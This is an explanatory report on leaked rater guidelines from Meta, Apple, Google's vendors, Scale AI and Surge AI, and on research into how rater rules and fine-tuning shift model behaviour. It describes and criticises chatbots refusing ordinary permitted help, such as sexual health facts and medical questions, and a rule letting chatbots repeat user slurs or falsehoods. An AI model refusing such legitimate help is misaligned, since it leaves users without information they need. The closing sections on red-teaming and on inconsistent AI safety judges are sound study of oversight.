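Meta's guidelines still let chatbots discuss child sexual abuse for academic, educational or clinical purposes, and defined "discuss" as "providing information without visualization", according to TechBriefly's *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025). A chatbot could therefore explain how an abuser wins a child's trust, but not act it out or depict it. Without this exception, a chatbot might refuse to answer a child who asked whether an adult's behaviour was abusive.

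Meta also made an exception for literature that let minors ask for a non-sexual love story in the style of *Romeo and Juliet*, as long as neither the user nor the chatbot was a character in it. This distinction is sensible because it lets minors read about romance, an ordinary part of growing up, without having one with a company's software.

Elsewhere the new rules look overcautious. Chatbots could not advise minors on potentially romantic physical contact, such as hugging or holding hands. A 15-year-old who asks whether it is all right to hold someone's hand on a first date is asking about manners and consent, and a short, kind answer would do no harm. Fox News' *Leaked Meta documents show how AI chatbots handle child exploitation* reports that Meta did allow non-sexual advice about social challenges, so the teenager could presumably get help with asking for the date.

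### Abortion and sexual health

In February 2026, Mother Jones (2026) published details of more internal documents, covering conversations with users under 18. According to these documents, in September 2025 Meta began prohibiting content that discusses or describes sexual acts or pleasure with teenagers. Chatbots were to refer teenagers who asked about suicide or self-harm to mental health resources, and those who asked about eating disorders to a hotline and a trained counsellor.

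The documents also barred "advice or opinion about sexual health". Meta applied this to puberty, menstruation, contraception, the prevention of HIV and other infections, consent and abstinence. A chatbot could not encourage a teenager to use condoms or menstrual products. It also could not help a user obtain an abortion, say where to get one, or offer a value judgement for or against abortion.

Meta replied that its chatbots give teenagers facts about sexual health and withhold only advice and opinions. That distinction works for some questions, since teenagers told that condoms greatly reduce the risk of HIV can conclude that they should use them. It makes no sense when a 12-year-old who lied about her age asks what to do about her first period. She needs someone to suggest a pad, which is advice but not a matter of opinion.

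Meta's explanation does not cover the abortion rule, because a clinic's address is a fact. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that Meta would offer teenagers extra sources of help for eating disorders or suicide but not for a safe abortion.

Hoffman-Andrews sees this as a concession to conservatives, at a time when the Trump administration was pressing AI companies over "woke" models. Some of the wording fits his reading poorly, because Meta also forbade its chatbots to judge abortion wrong or to give advice on abstinence, which many conservatives would like teenagers to hear. The rules look more like an attempt to avoid a contested subject, perhaps for fear of angry parents or of the states that have banned abortion. Avoidance still affects a pregnant teenager who wants an abortion more than a teenager who opposes it, because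 she may need the missing information within days, while the other teenager only misses an opinion she probably already holds.

The rules also came to matter more because, by the time Mother Jones published them, Meta had said it would block teenagers from its character chatbots but still let them use Meta AI. The company described Meta AI as a source of "helpful information and educational opportunities". In the magazine's test, Meta AI was even stricter than the documents required.

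### Correction under pressure

Meta's lawyers, policy staff and ethicist had approved a rule that allowed its chatbots to talk romantically with children. The company withdrew the rule within about two weeks of hearing from Reuters, and it seems unlikely that it would have acted as fast without questions from the press.

Meta changed its rule about children but left the passages on race and false information as they were, although Reuters had asked about those too. The rule about children had brought Meta the most pressure. It led the coverage and, as Reuters' *Meta curbs AI flirty chats, self-harm talk with teens* (2025) noted, was the one that alarmed lawmakers from both parties. Public disagreement can't be the whole reason Meta kept the other passages, since few Americans of either party want a chatbot to write that Black people are stupid.

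This kind of pressure also pushes a company to refuse more. A chatbot that flirts with a child makes headlines around the world, but the press rarely covers one that won't explain contraception and leaves a teenager to look elsewhere. Staff who had just been through the August scandal therefore had a strong incentive to ban too much. When Mother Jones did write about the sexual health rules, Meta defended them.

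By then the rules were about five months old, dating from the same month that Business Insider obtained its excerpt, which news outlets covered as an improvement in child safety. Both accounts accurately described the parts of the rules they were based on. If Meta had published the whole revision in September, as Gardner had asked in August, parents and doctors could have welcomed the ban on romantic roleplay while objecting to the rules on sexual health.

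## What did Apple, Google and the data vendors tell raters?

Apple revised its rules for raters in early 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to the White House, and Politico later obtained one version from before the change and one from after. Apple was not responding to a scandal, as Meta was when it rewrote its rules. Apple is therefore the best case for examining whether politics in Washington affected what a company told its raters.

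### Apple's manual of January 2025

The 170-page Apple manual that Search Engine Land summarised is dated one week after Trump's inauguration. Of the manual's six scales, harmfulness was the most important for political questions. Apple listed eight kinds of harmful answer: intolerant content, indecent conduct, extreme harm such as encouraging suicide, psychological danger such as emotional manipulation, misconduct, disinformation, privacy risks and anything about the Apple brand. Raters had to call an answer harmful if it clearly belonged to one of these categories, even if every word was true.

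Apple's broad category of intolerance covered "bias" as well as hate speech, discrimination, prejudice and bigotry. Raters can agree fairly easily that a slur is hateful, but they will disagree much more about whether an accurate crime figure is biased if the chatbot doesn't explain the causes. Apple's raters could grade doubtful answers "maybe harmful" to record their uncertainty, but this would not help them agree on what counts as bias.

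Apple's rule on truthfulness could also discourage corrections. If a user supplied a text, Apple wanted the answer to rely only on that text, and an answer that brought in outside facts counted as untruthful even when the facts were right. Suppose a user pastes in an article claiming that a vaccine causes infertility and asks for a summary. Correcting the claim would break the rule, but repeating it might count as disinformation. The summary could avoid both problems by attributing the claim to the article, but a user who trusts the article would still not learn that the claim is false.

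Apple told raters to fail an answer that refused a task without good reason, but to give credit for politely declining an unsafe one. It also told them to mark down unnecessary opinions. An assistant trained this way would answer most political questions without taking a side.

### The edits of March 2025

Politico compared guidelines TransPerfect raters used from 2024 into early 2025 with a version Apple issued in March. 9to5Mac, AppleInsider and MobileSyrup (*How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump’s nonsense*) describe the main differences in their accounts of the story.

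| Subject | 2024 version | March 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerance | Harmful, and marked by "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality" | Definition gone, but discrimination still harmful |
| Systemic racism | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Diversity policies | Not listed as sensitive | Sensitive, and described as "controversial" |
| Vaccines and elections | Not listed as sensitive | Sensitive |
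| Disputed territories | Sensitive in general | Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan added by name |
| A user asks why Trump supporters are so radical | Possible discrimination by political affiliation | "Radical" may be inflammatory and may stereotype a group |
| Mentions of Trump | 3 | 11 |

The change to the definition of intolerance could have affected the most answers. Suppose a user asks for an essay arguing that companies should end their diversity programmes. Under the 2024 wording, a rater could reasonably have marked the essay as harmful for showing reluctance to embrace diversity, and preferred a refusal. To do the same under the March wording, the rater would have to find discrimination in the essay itself. The new rule is fairer to the user, because many people oppose diversity programmes without being hostile to anyone. But it may also let through hostile essays that the old definition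 would have caught.

The effect of dropping systemic racism from the instructions is harder to judge, because none of the three accounts quotes what Apple had written about it. 9to5Mac describes a section, while AppleInsider and MobileSyrup describe only a mention. The deletion removed a political position if Apple had told raters to treat systemic racism as an established fact, but it changed much less if Apple had only used the term as an example of intolerance.

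AppleInsider explains that Apple's new entries on the sensitive list required raters to look more closely at how the model handled a controversial topic and to expect more consideration, context and evidence. The entries did not forbid anything. The requirement is sensible for answers about diversity policies or elections, but it would do harm on vaccines if raters took "context" to mean adding a second point of view for balance.

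Apple's handling of the question about Trump's supporters changed less than the headlines suggested. Apple warned raters about the question in both versions of its instructions. The older label, "discriminatory", was arguably more severe than the newer "inflammatory", because discrimination was on Apple's list of harms, though AppleInsider describes the change as an escalation. In the newer version, Apple objected to calling an entire group radical, so a rater who applied that reasoning would be just as careful with a question about why Democrats are so radical.

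The number of times Apple's manual mentions Trump is weak evidence for any conclusion. AppleInsider complains that Politico reported the count without context. A manual about sensitive topics would naturally mention a divisive politician somewhat more often after he takes office.

### Apple as a sensitive topic

Apple also asked raters to be careful with questions about Apple. iThinkDifferent's *How Trump’s return is reshaping Apple AI guidelines ahead of 2026 launch* reports that this included questions about chief executive Tim Cook, executives Craig Federighi and Eddy Cue, and the late co-founder Steve Jobs. AppleInsider considers it neither controversial nor unusual for a company to guard against remarks that disparage its executives.

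Apple's rules on disinformation already cover invented scandals about Cook, which a company may reasonably want to prevent. A separate rule for Apple therefore matters mainly when the criticism is true or open to debate, such as when a user asks whether Cook was wrong to give Trump a glass award in 2025. Apple had an obvious interest in how its assistant answered such questions, and it also set the standard by which raters judged the answers.

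Particle.news' *Apple Disputes Report of AI Guideline Changes Tied to Trump’s Return* describes this category, "Apple Brand Impacts", as new in March, but the January manual already listed "Apple brand" among its harms. Apple may have added the category between the 2024 version and late January, or the January manual may belong to a different series from the March document. The second explanation is plausible because the January manual has 170 pages and the March document has 125. Since the two may belong to different series, the "intolerant" category in the January manual does not prove that Apple removed its definition of intolerance over the next six weeks or so.

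Apple's March guidelines also added sections on what Apple called "longitudinal risks", such as users becoming emotionally attached to AI, easily produced disinformation and jobs lost to automation. Apple offered no clear solutions to these risks. The new sections have little to do with Trump's agenda, and neither do Crimea and Kashmir, which are sensitive subjects for any company that sells phones around the world. So a wish to appease the president can explain at most some of the edits.

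### Timing and motive

Apple denied any change of policy and told Politico that it regularly updates the topics it gives to vendors. Phil Shawe, TransPerfect's president and co-chief executive, called the claims "completely false", although Politico noted that he did not specify which ones. He said Apple had sent more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed any policy.

Those denials cover less than they seem to, because Apple can keep the same four principles while changing the rules that raters use to pick the better answer. The figure of 70 updates is more useful because it means Apple revised its guidelines more than once a week on average, so it would have issued new ones in March 2025 whoever was president. But that frequency doesn't explain what Apple put in any particular update.

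The circumstantial evidence of political pressure is fairly good. Nolan (2025), in *Trump puts pressure on Apple to scrap DEI efforts*, reported in late February that Trump had urged Apple on his social network to drop its diversity programmes, just after its shareholders had voted in favour of them. Cook had already said that Apple's approach might have to change to comply with the law. Within about five weeks, Apple's guidelines described diversity policies as controversial.

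AppleInsider disagrees, arguing that Apple was simply updating its guidelines to keep up with the news, and that a company trying to please Trump would not have stood by its diversity programmes and green energy projects. The first argument is strong for the new entries on the sensitive list, because a president's attacks make diversity programmes more controversial, and even an editor who supported them would have to add them. It is weaker for the definition of intolerance, because news about diversity programmes gave Apple no need to delete it.

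Later events have weakened the second argument. In January 2026 Apple removed most references to diversity from the material for its annual shareholder meeting, including its criteria for board candidates, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Scales Back Diversity Language for Board Director Nominees* (2026). That change came ten months after Apple edited its guidelines, so it can't show why Apple made those edits, but it does show that Apple was willing to change its public language on the same subject.

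The raters could not have answered the question either. Apple did not officially tell them it was the client, though its name appeared dozens of times in the documents. They judged about 30 prompts a day in an office that banned phones and were not allowed to discuss the project outside work. They would have noticed that a definition was missing, but nothing in these accounts suggests anyone told them why.

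### Google and the preachy chatbot

Google was concerned with tone. In Project Mint, which Scale AI ran through its platform Outlier, raters had to recognise "preachy" answers. Their instructions used forms of the word "preach" 123 times.

Complaints about excessive caution were common in the industry. During the backlash against Google's Gemini in early 2024, Varnham O'Regan and Huang reported in *Meta Wants Llama 3 to Handle Contentious Questions* that Meta's senior leaders considered Llama 2 too "safe". Its safeguards kept it from answering a wide range of controversial questions, and Meta wanted the next version to be more helpful.

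A rule against preaching is easy to apply when a user asks for a cheap way to heat a house and the chatbot lectures them on carbon emissions. It should not apply to a warning about mixing painkillers with alcohol, which the user may need. The rule is harder to apply to political requests. If a user asks for a speech in favour of deporting illegal immigrants and the chatbot adds a paragraph on the suffering of separated families, some raters will consider the addition preachy, while others will think it relevant.

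Even so, a rule about tone is fairer than xAI's warning about "woke ideology", because a chatbot can preach from any political position. A rater could mark down a lecture on the sanctity of marriage as readily as one on privilege. As with Grok, though, applying the rule to a model that already leaned left would have removed more progressive remarks than conservative ones.

Google's contractors also compared Bard's answers with ChatGPT's and rewrote Bard's to match or beat them, as The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* recalls. This is an efficient way to catch up with a rival, but if ChatGPT answered a question about gun control cautiously, a rater could pass that caution on to Bard even if Google had never written a rule about guns.

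### GlobalLogic's raters and the question of expertise

GlobalLogic, which Hitachi owns, began this work for Google in 2023 with 25 "super raters". Workers interviewed for the Guardian investigation *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart* (Bansal, 2025) said it later had almost 2,000, most of them in the United States. Many had been teachers or writers, and some had doctorates. Pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for super raters.

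Until December 2024, GlobalLogic told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in a subject such as coding or mathematics. Google then withdrew that option. Android Authority quotes the new rule, under which raters should "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the expertise for the rest.

The new rule makes some sense, because a rater with no medical training can still see that an answer about heart disease is rude, ignores half the question or runs to ten pages, and Google can give less weight to ratings that come with a note. But a non-expert is also likely to reward an answer for sounding confident. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined GlobalLogic in autumn 2024, had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. She told Bansal that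 she imagined a newly diagnosed patient reading what she was editing.

Deadlines made careful checking harder. One rater's time limit for a task fell from 30 minutes to 15, and in that time she had to read, check and rate about 500 words or more. Raters also handled "sensitivity tasks", which included prompts about when corruption is good or how conscripting child soldiers might be beneficial. A good answer about corruption might discuss some economists' argument that bribes can speed up a bad bureaucracy, and why others disagree, but a rater in a hurry could easily penalise it for taking the question seriously.

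When raters disagreed about a case, they had to meet and reach a consensus. One worker said the more domineering person bullied the other into changing the rating. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told Bansal that such meetings can improve accuracy, but people with more motivation or cultural capital may sway the result. Requiring consensus matters most for political answers, where disagreement may be the most useful thing raters can report. If half of them find an answer biased and half find it fair, a forced consensus hides the split from Google.

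### Repeating a user's slurs

GlobalLogic gave Google's raters new guidelines in April 2025, and Bansal saw a copy. A chatbot could now repeat hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence, gore or lies without committing a safety violation, as long as it had not generated the material itself. Rachael Sawyer, a rater from Texas, said the rule on racial slurs changed in February, and that the model could not use them at all before then.

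There is a good case for relaxing a total ban. A chatbot that can't repeat offensive words is of little use to a woman who wants an abusive message translated, or to a teacher who wants help explaining a racist passage in a novel.

GlobalLogic's rule went further than those cases require, because it depended on who used the words first, not on why. As Bansal describes it, if a user typed a slur and asked the chatbot to chant it back, the chatbot could do so without a safety violation. It would still be joining in the abuse, and a group of teenagers could post the result as a joke. The rule's inclusion of lies is also troubling. If a user gave the wrong date for an election and asked for a reminder to send to neighbours, the chatbot would repeat a falsehood that could cause people to miss the vote.

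Google said its policies on hate speech had not changed. Bansal connects the rule to an exceptions clause that Google added to its public generative AI policy in December 2024. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes the update as clarifying the language without adding policies or changing enforcement.

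Google's public clause overlaps with the raters' rule, but it requires a judgment about purpose or benefit, a test the teacher would pass and the teenagers would fail. GlobalLogic's rule, as reported, has no such condition. GlobalLogic may have chosen a test that its raters could apply. Bansal notes that a rater may not see the context that would reveal a user's purpose, whereas anyone can check whether a word appeared in the user's message.

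The rule also covered only safety violations, so a rater could still have graded the chanted slur as a poor answer for other reasons. The document came from GlobalLogic, so Google may not have written this part of it. But GlobalLogic had passed on Google's rule about skipping prompts, and Google defended its policies in its reply to Bansal and did not disown the document.

Raters who disliked these changes had little power to resist them. GlobalLogic had been laying people off since the start of 2025, and its rating team had shrunk to roughly 1,500. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) reports that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in August 2025. Workers alleged that these layoffs were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions.

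### Scale AI's files

Scale AI's documents for Meta covered users' prompts as well as the chatbot's answers. Workers sorted prompts into two tiers, according to Asim BN's *New Documents Expose Meta's Complex AI Filters for Sensitive Content* (2025). They rejected prompts involving hate, child abuse or explicit sex, and flagged those about gender, young people's problems or mild conspiracy theories for more careful review without blocking them.

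The second tier grouped very different users together. A teenager who asks what "non-binary" means needs a plain definition, while a user who insists that the moon landings were faked needs a correction. If raters treated the topic of gender as a warning sign, they might come to prefer guarded answers even when the question was simple.

One example in the first tier was a request to act out a date between characters from a novel about the sexual exploitation of a minor. Workers on the Scale AI project had to reject it, partly because of the source. Yet until August 2025, Meta's main standards allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, so a contractor following them could approve a flirtatious message to a child. The two documents served different projects, which may be why the conflict went unnoticed.

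Meta had a simpler rule for a project in which workers recorded conversations to train a chatbot's voice. They could ask it to talk like a wizard or an excited student, but had to avoid sex, politics, violence and real people. Leaving out politics does no harm when the purpose is to teach a cheerful tone, but a general assistant can't avoid the subject because people will ask it how to vote.

Scale AI had other safety documents, including a 46-page guide called "Air Galoshes". Some safety work is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a chatbot break its rules so that the developer can fix the faults. Instructions for this work contain offensive requests, and a reader who sees one out of context may think the company wanted the chatbot to fulfil it.

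Meta later paid contractors to red-team its rivals' chatbots by posing as teenagers, according to The Next Web. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, reviewed some of the prompts. She thought that a long project using fake children's accounts went beyond normal industry practice, and that safety could become a cover for anticompetitive behaviour.

Most of what Scale AI exposed in its public Google Docs was less political. Ticong describes labelled audio clips for Meta and an xAI project called "Xylophone", which had 700 prompts meant to improve Grok's conversation on a wide range of subjects. Xylophone was one of at least ten xAI projects in the files, so the rules on "woke ideology" were a small part of the work that xAI paid for.

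The files also exposed contractors' private email addresses, which Scale AI had listed beside labels such as "low quality" and "cheating". One document was titled "Good and Bad Folks". After Business Insider's story, the company stopped its users from sharing such files publicly and promised to investigate.

### Surge AI's safety guidance

Surge AI's 83-page "Updated Safety Guidance" is the fullest of the vendor documents. According to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), Surge told workers that most of the changes let chatbots do "MORE than we allowed them to do before". Surge also said that workers who kept marking harmless answers as unsafe were probably misreading or overthinking the rules.

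Surge taught the rules through pairs of similar requests. A chatbot should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people want to push a "gay agenda", but it could tell a joke about gay people if the joke was not insulting. Surge suggested one about straight and gay French fries. It reasoned that the user might want inoffensive humour, so the chatbot did not need to assume bad intent. This approach is better than refusing every joke about a minority, which would treat the subject as shameful.

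In another pair, the chatbot should not answer a user who asks how to break into an office building, but could explain in general terms how people do it. A burglar can get around this distinction by changing one word of the question. The limit on detail does more to prevent harm, because a general remark about unlocked entrances gives a burglar no new information and may help an office manager.

Surge also told workers that a chatbot must not encourage illegal behaviour that could cause harm. As Futurism points out, "illegal" is vague because laws differ between countries. Abortion is a crime in some American states and a public service in others, and some countries imprison people for gay relationships. A worker who applied the rule strictly would have to know where the user lived, and might then have to treat support for a gay teenager as encouraging a crime. Because the rule covers only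 behaviour that could cause harm, a worker could avoid some of these results, but only by disagreeing with the lawmakers about what is harmful.

Surge was far stricter about medicine. It banned medical advice entirely and told workers to have the chatbot refer the user to a professional. Elsewhere it told them to respect expert consensus on science and medicine. If a parent asked whether to give a child the measles vaccine, a worker who treated the question as one about science would have the chatbot give the consensus, while a worker who treated it as a request for advice would have it refer the parent to a professional. The referral would be the worse answer, because the consensus on this vaccine is very clear.

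Thomas le Bonniec, a researcher at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Inc. that such instructions leave a "murky, gray zone" and require workers to guess whether a user is curious or dangerous. He is right that this is difficult, but his criticism of another rule is weaker. Surge told workers to mark claims that AI would take over the world as "Unrelated to Safety", which le Bonniec thought reflected a belief that technology solves everything. The workers were judging whether an answer was dangerous to write, not whether AI was dangerous. A chatbot that discusses an AI takeover gives nobody the means to cause one, so someone very worried about the risk could have written the same rule.

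Surge told Inc. that its examples were provocative on purpose, because a model has to learn what danger looks like. That explains why Surge included a request for a homophobic essay, but not why it told workers that a chatbot should handle such requests the way it did. Surge's clients included Google and OpenAI, but Inc. does not link the guidance to a particular client, so the guidance isn't evidence of what either company wanted.

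### The same request under different rules

Race, gender, sexuality and health recur across these rulebooks. Elections are prominent only in Apple's, and diversity policies only in Apple's and xAI's. Even where the subjects overlap, raters following different rulebooks would have treated the same answer differently.

Apple's raters might have called the essay against corporate diversity programmes intolerant in 2024, but in March 2025 they would have looked for context and evidence. Surge's workers would probably have accepted it if it criticised a policy, and rejected it if it made claims about everyone in a minority. Raters on Project Mint would have objected if the chatbot had added a lecture on inclusion. The essay would have easily met Meta's standards, which accepted much worse about Black people. xAI's reviewers were told to challenge progressive positions, so they had the least reason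 to question it.

The order is different on health. Surge wanted no medical advice, while Apple wanted accurate answers and treated medical falsehoods as harmful. Google expected raters without medical knowledge to judge what they could. Meta banned definitive advice but tolerated the claim about healing crystals. Apple's rule serves patients best, as long as raters can recognise falsehoods.

The companies also moved in different directions. Surge was already loosening its rules in July 2024, four months before Trump's election, and Meta had wanted its model to answer more contentious questions since early that year. Users dislike refusals and lectures, so both companies had a commercial reason to relax their rules whoever won. GlobalLogic's change on slurs came after Trump took office, but the same reason could explain it. It could only partly explain Apple's edits, which dropped a definition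 that could have led to refusals but added subjects for raters to scrutinise.

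## How does a written rule change what the model learns?

Developers usually train a chatbot on its raters' labels, not on the raters' manual, so a rule about diversity programmes or vaccines affects the chatbot only if it changes which answers raters prefer. The leaked documents show seven ways a rule can do this.

| Device | Example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Apple's 2024 definition of intolerance | Which answers belong in a category |
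| Graded examples with reasons | Meta's acceptable and unacceptable answers | How raters decide similar cases |
| Rating scales | Apple's block on top grades for slightly harmful answers | Which faults outweigh which merits |
| Lists of sensitive topics | Apple's additions of March 2025 | Where raters look hardest for faults |
| Choice of prompts | xAI's focus on feminism and socialism | Which subjects get labels at all |
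| Selection and removal of raters | xAI's alleged filtering of left-leaning tutors | Whose views fill the gaps in the rules |
| Limits on personal judgment | Scale AI's order not to use it about harm | What raters do when they disagree with a rule |

A company can slant a chatbot's training through its choice of prompts, even if its written rules are neutral. Suppose raters must mark down any answer that takes a political side, but nine in ten of their prompts are about feminism or socialism. The chatbot will get far more practice at staying neutral on those subjects than on nationalism or tax cuts. Anyone who saw the rule but not the prompts would think the training was even-handed.

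Scale AI told its workers not to use their personal judgment about harm. A vendor has good reason to give such an order, since its client is paying for one policy rather than each worker's own. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) says raters can extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence, or decide on their own authority. Scale AI's order limits them to the first role. A company may then lose its best warning of a bad rule, such as Meta's rule on romantic talk with children.

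### What instructions do to human labels

Raters have to fall back on personal judgment wherever the rules run out, and preventing that takes very detailed rules. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 60 people, randomly assigned to three equal groups, all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave its personal opinion, another followed detailed guidelines, and the third had only a short definition of hate speech. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.78 for the group with detailed guidelines, 0.20 for the group giving personal opinions and 0.15 for the group with the short definition.

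So the short definition was no better than none. A bare warning about "woke ideology" would probably have done as little to make xAI's tutors consistent, which suggests that the marked examples mattered more than the phrase that drew press coverage. High agreement shows that raters are applying the company's view instead of their own, not that their labels are right.

The form of the question matters too. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote simple rules about office clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments. They asked some people whether a picture or comment broke the rule, and others only whether it had the features the rule prohibited, such as obscene language. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 people answered each version of the question for every item.

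People found fewer violations when asked whether something broke a rule than when asked whether it had the features the rule prohibits, although the two questions should logically give the same result. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone. Models trained on the answers about features found too many violations, and lost as much accuracy as if the researchers had thrown away at least half of the training data.

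Apple's raters ticked categories of harm, which resembles answering the experiment's question about features, although Apple's raters knew what the categories were for. Apple's form may therefore have produced stricter labels than simply asking whether the answer was acceptable. This is a guess, because nobody in the experiment was grading a chatbot.

Graded examples affect raters who write text as well as raters who judge it. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets that paid workers had written to test language models. On average, 73 per cent of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared a simple wording pattern, and so did about 61 per cent of what the workers wrote. In one dataset, about 36 per cent of the examples began with "What is the name", as did about 59 per cent of the workers' questions. When the researchers collected new questions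 for two of the datasets without showing workers any examples, the patterns became much rarer.

Most of these datasets were reading and reasoning exercises, far from politics, but Meta's sample answers could have tempted contractors in the same way.

### From labels to the chatbot

The usual reward model rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

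P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted chance that a rater picks A depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero gives each answer an even chance, and the further A's score is above the other, the closer A's chance gets to 100%. Engineers start from the labels and adjust the scores until the formula's predictions match them. If a share p of raters picks A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p).

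The chatbot then trains on these scores. A penalty holds it near the original model, because a chatbot that pursued the score alone could end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. In the ideal case, the trained chatbot gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(r / b)

where b sets how closely training holds the chatbot to the original model. With a large b the chatbot barely changes, and with a small b the scores dominate.

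xAI's demand for "a hard yes" to the question about racism against white people makes a convenient example. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose Grok has two possible answers, a flat yes and a yes that also explains the sociologists' definition. Without the rule, the tutors split evenly. With it, 90 per cent of them choose the flat yes. The reward gap is then ln 9, or about 2.2, and at b = 1 the odds of the flat yes rise ninefold.

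| Tutors | Share choosing the flat yes | Reward gap | Change in odds at b = 1 | How often the chatbot says a flat yes, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 0 | None | 10% |
| Rule | 90% | 2.2 | × 9 | 50% |
| Rule, but one tutor in five chooses at random | 82% | 1.5 | × 4.6 | 34% |

The careless fifth of tutors pick the flat yes half the time, which lowers the overall share to 82 per cent. This weakens the rule's effect but doesn't reverse it, and the developer can compensate by loosening the penalty. At b = 0.5, the odds rise about 21-fold even with the careless tutors. But a looser penalty amplifies every accidental pattern in the labels in the same way.

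Pooling votes also strengthens a rule's effect. If three tutors judge each pair independently and the company keeps only the majority verdict, the share of verdicts that follow the rule rises from 90 per cent to about 97 per cent, and the odds increase 35-fold instead of ninefold. GlobalLogic's consensus meetings could have strengthened the effect of Google's rules in a similar way, if the resulting labels were used in training.

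The formula is weak on political questions because it assigns a gap of zero both to two answers that nobody can tell apart and to two answers that divide raters into equal and angry camps. The reward model therefore treats a rule that settles a bitter dispute like any other tie-break. The basic formula also ignores how strongly raters prefer an answer, so one of Apple's "slightly better" labels would count as much as a "much better" unless engineers added the difference to the formula.

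Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the same pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. In theory this gives the same result, so the arithmetic for the "hard yes" rule does not change.

### Prompts that no rater saw

Raters judge answers to only a tiny fraction of the questions that users will ask. A reward model is a neural network, not a list of approved answers, so an adjustment that raises the score of one answer also raises the scores of other texts with similar features.

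It is hard to tell which features count as similar. The tutors' preference for a flat yes could reflect a preference for short answers, for answers without definitions, or for answers that conservatives like. Labels on that one question can't distinguish these patterns, yet each would affect an answer about gun control differently. Labels on other questions narrow the possibilities. If tutors also reward giving differing views equal weight on another subject, as one of xAI's examples did, a preference for bluntness alone no longer explains their choices.

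Preferences learned from feedback can carry over to new questions. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment that trained two copies of one model on the same questions and candidate answers, one with mostly Democratic feedback and the other with mostly Republican feedback. The copies then gave different answers to some of 160 divisive opinion questions that were not used in training. Stronger training on the feedback made their answers differ more.

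No two copies in the experiment received identical feedback, so some of the divergence may be due to chance. But the copies fell in the same political order run after run, which chance alone would not produce. This is good evidence that the choice of raters can shift a model's politics. If xAI did filter out left-leaning tutors, Grok could have moved to the right without any new rules. Detailed guidelines would have reduced the effect, since they leave less room for the tutors' own politics.

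*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) reports that training a model on one subject can shift its political leaning on others. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, defensible answers to economics questions. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Just 50 workplace-advice answers that stressed systemic causes of individual problems moved it about 90 per cent as far to the left as the left-leaning economics answers did. On open questions, such as what it thought of a particular group of people, 28 per cent of the right-leaning version's answers were extreme, compared with none of the original model's.

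A company's political rules would have less influence than this, because the labels produced under them would be mixed with many others. Graham and colleagues imitated this by adding an equal amount of ordinary assistant data. The left-leaning version kept about half of its shift, while the right-leaning version still differed significantly in only two of ten subject areas. The effect was also weaker when the economics answers had the tone of a typical chatbot, and in a smaller open model, Gemma 3. They trained their models to imitate written answers and used no ratings, so the findings apply most directly to raters who write or rewrite answers.

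The direction of the spread is not always predictable either. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a model to name sports teams from America's coastal states as its favourites, and another to name teams from the South, using about 100 examples for each. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Instead, their political answers changed in much the same way, with both becoming more favourable to abortion and to gun rights.

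One of Terry's explanations is that the copies had simply learned to express opinions, which the original model avoided. The "hard yes" rule could have a similar side effect. xAI's tutors might have meant to teach Grok one answer about racism but taught it to be blunt about everything, including questions where a blunt answer favours the left.

### When an AI applies the rules

Human labels are expensive, and many developers now have AI systems grade answers against written rules. The text of the rules then affects the labels more directly, because the labels don't depend on a person who may be tired or disagree with the rules.

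Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked AI graders to apply a safety policy to records of AI agents' actions and judge each record safe or unsafe. The strict and lenient versions of the policy covered the same risks, but where the strict one might prohibit "any violation", the lenient one prohibited "clear and significant violations". Five graders each judged 200 records under both versions. Switching to the lenient version changed between 32 and 71 per cent of each grader's verdicts, and 515 of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe.

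The researchers also reworded the policy, and three human annotators confirmed that its meaning had not changed. Some graders still changed their verdicts. When the exceptions moved to the front of the policy, DeepSeek V3.2 changed 9.1 per cent of its verdicts, beyond the changes it made when it saw the identical policy again. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable grader in the test, made no such extra changes.

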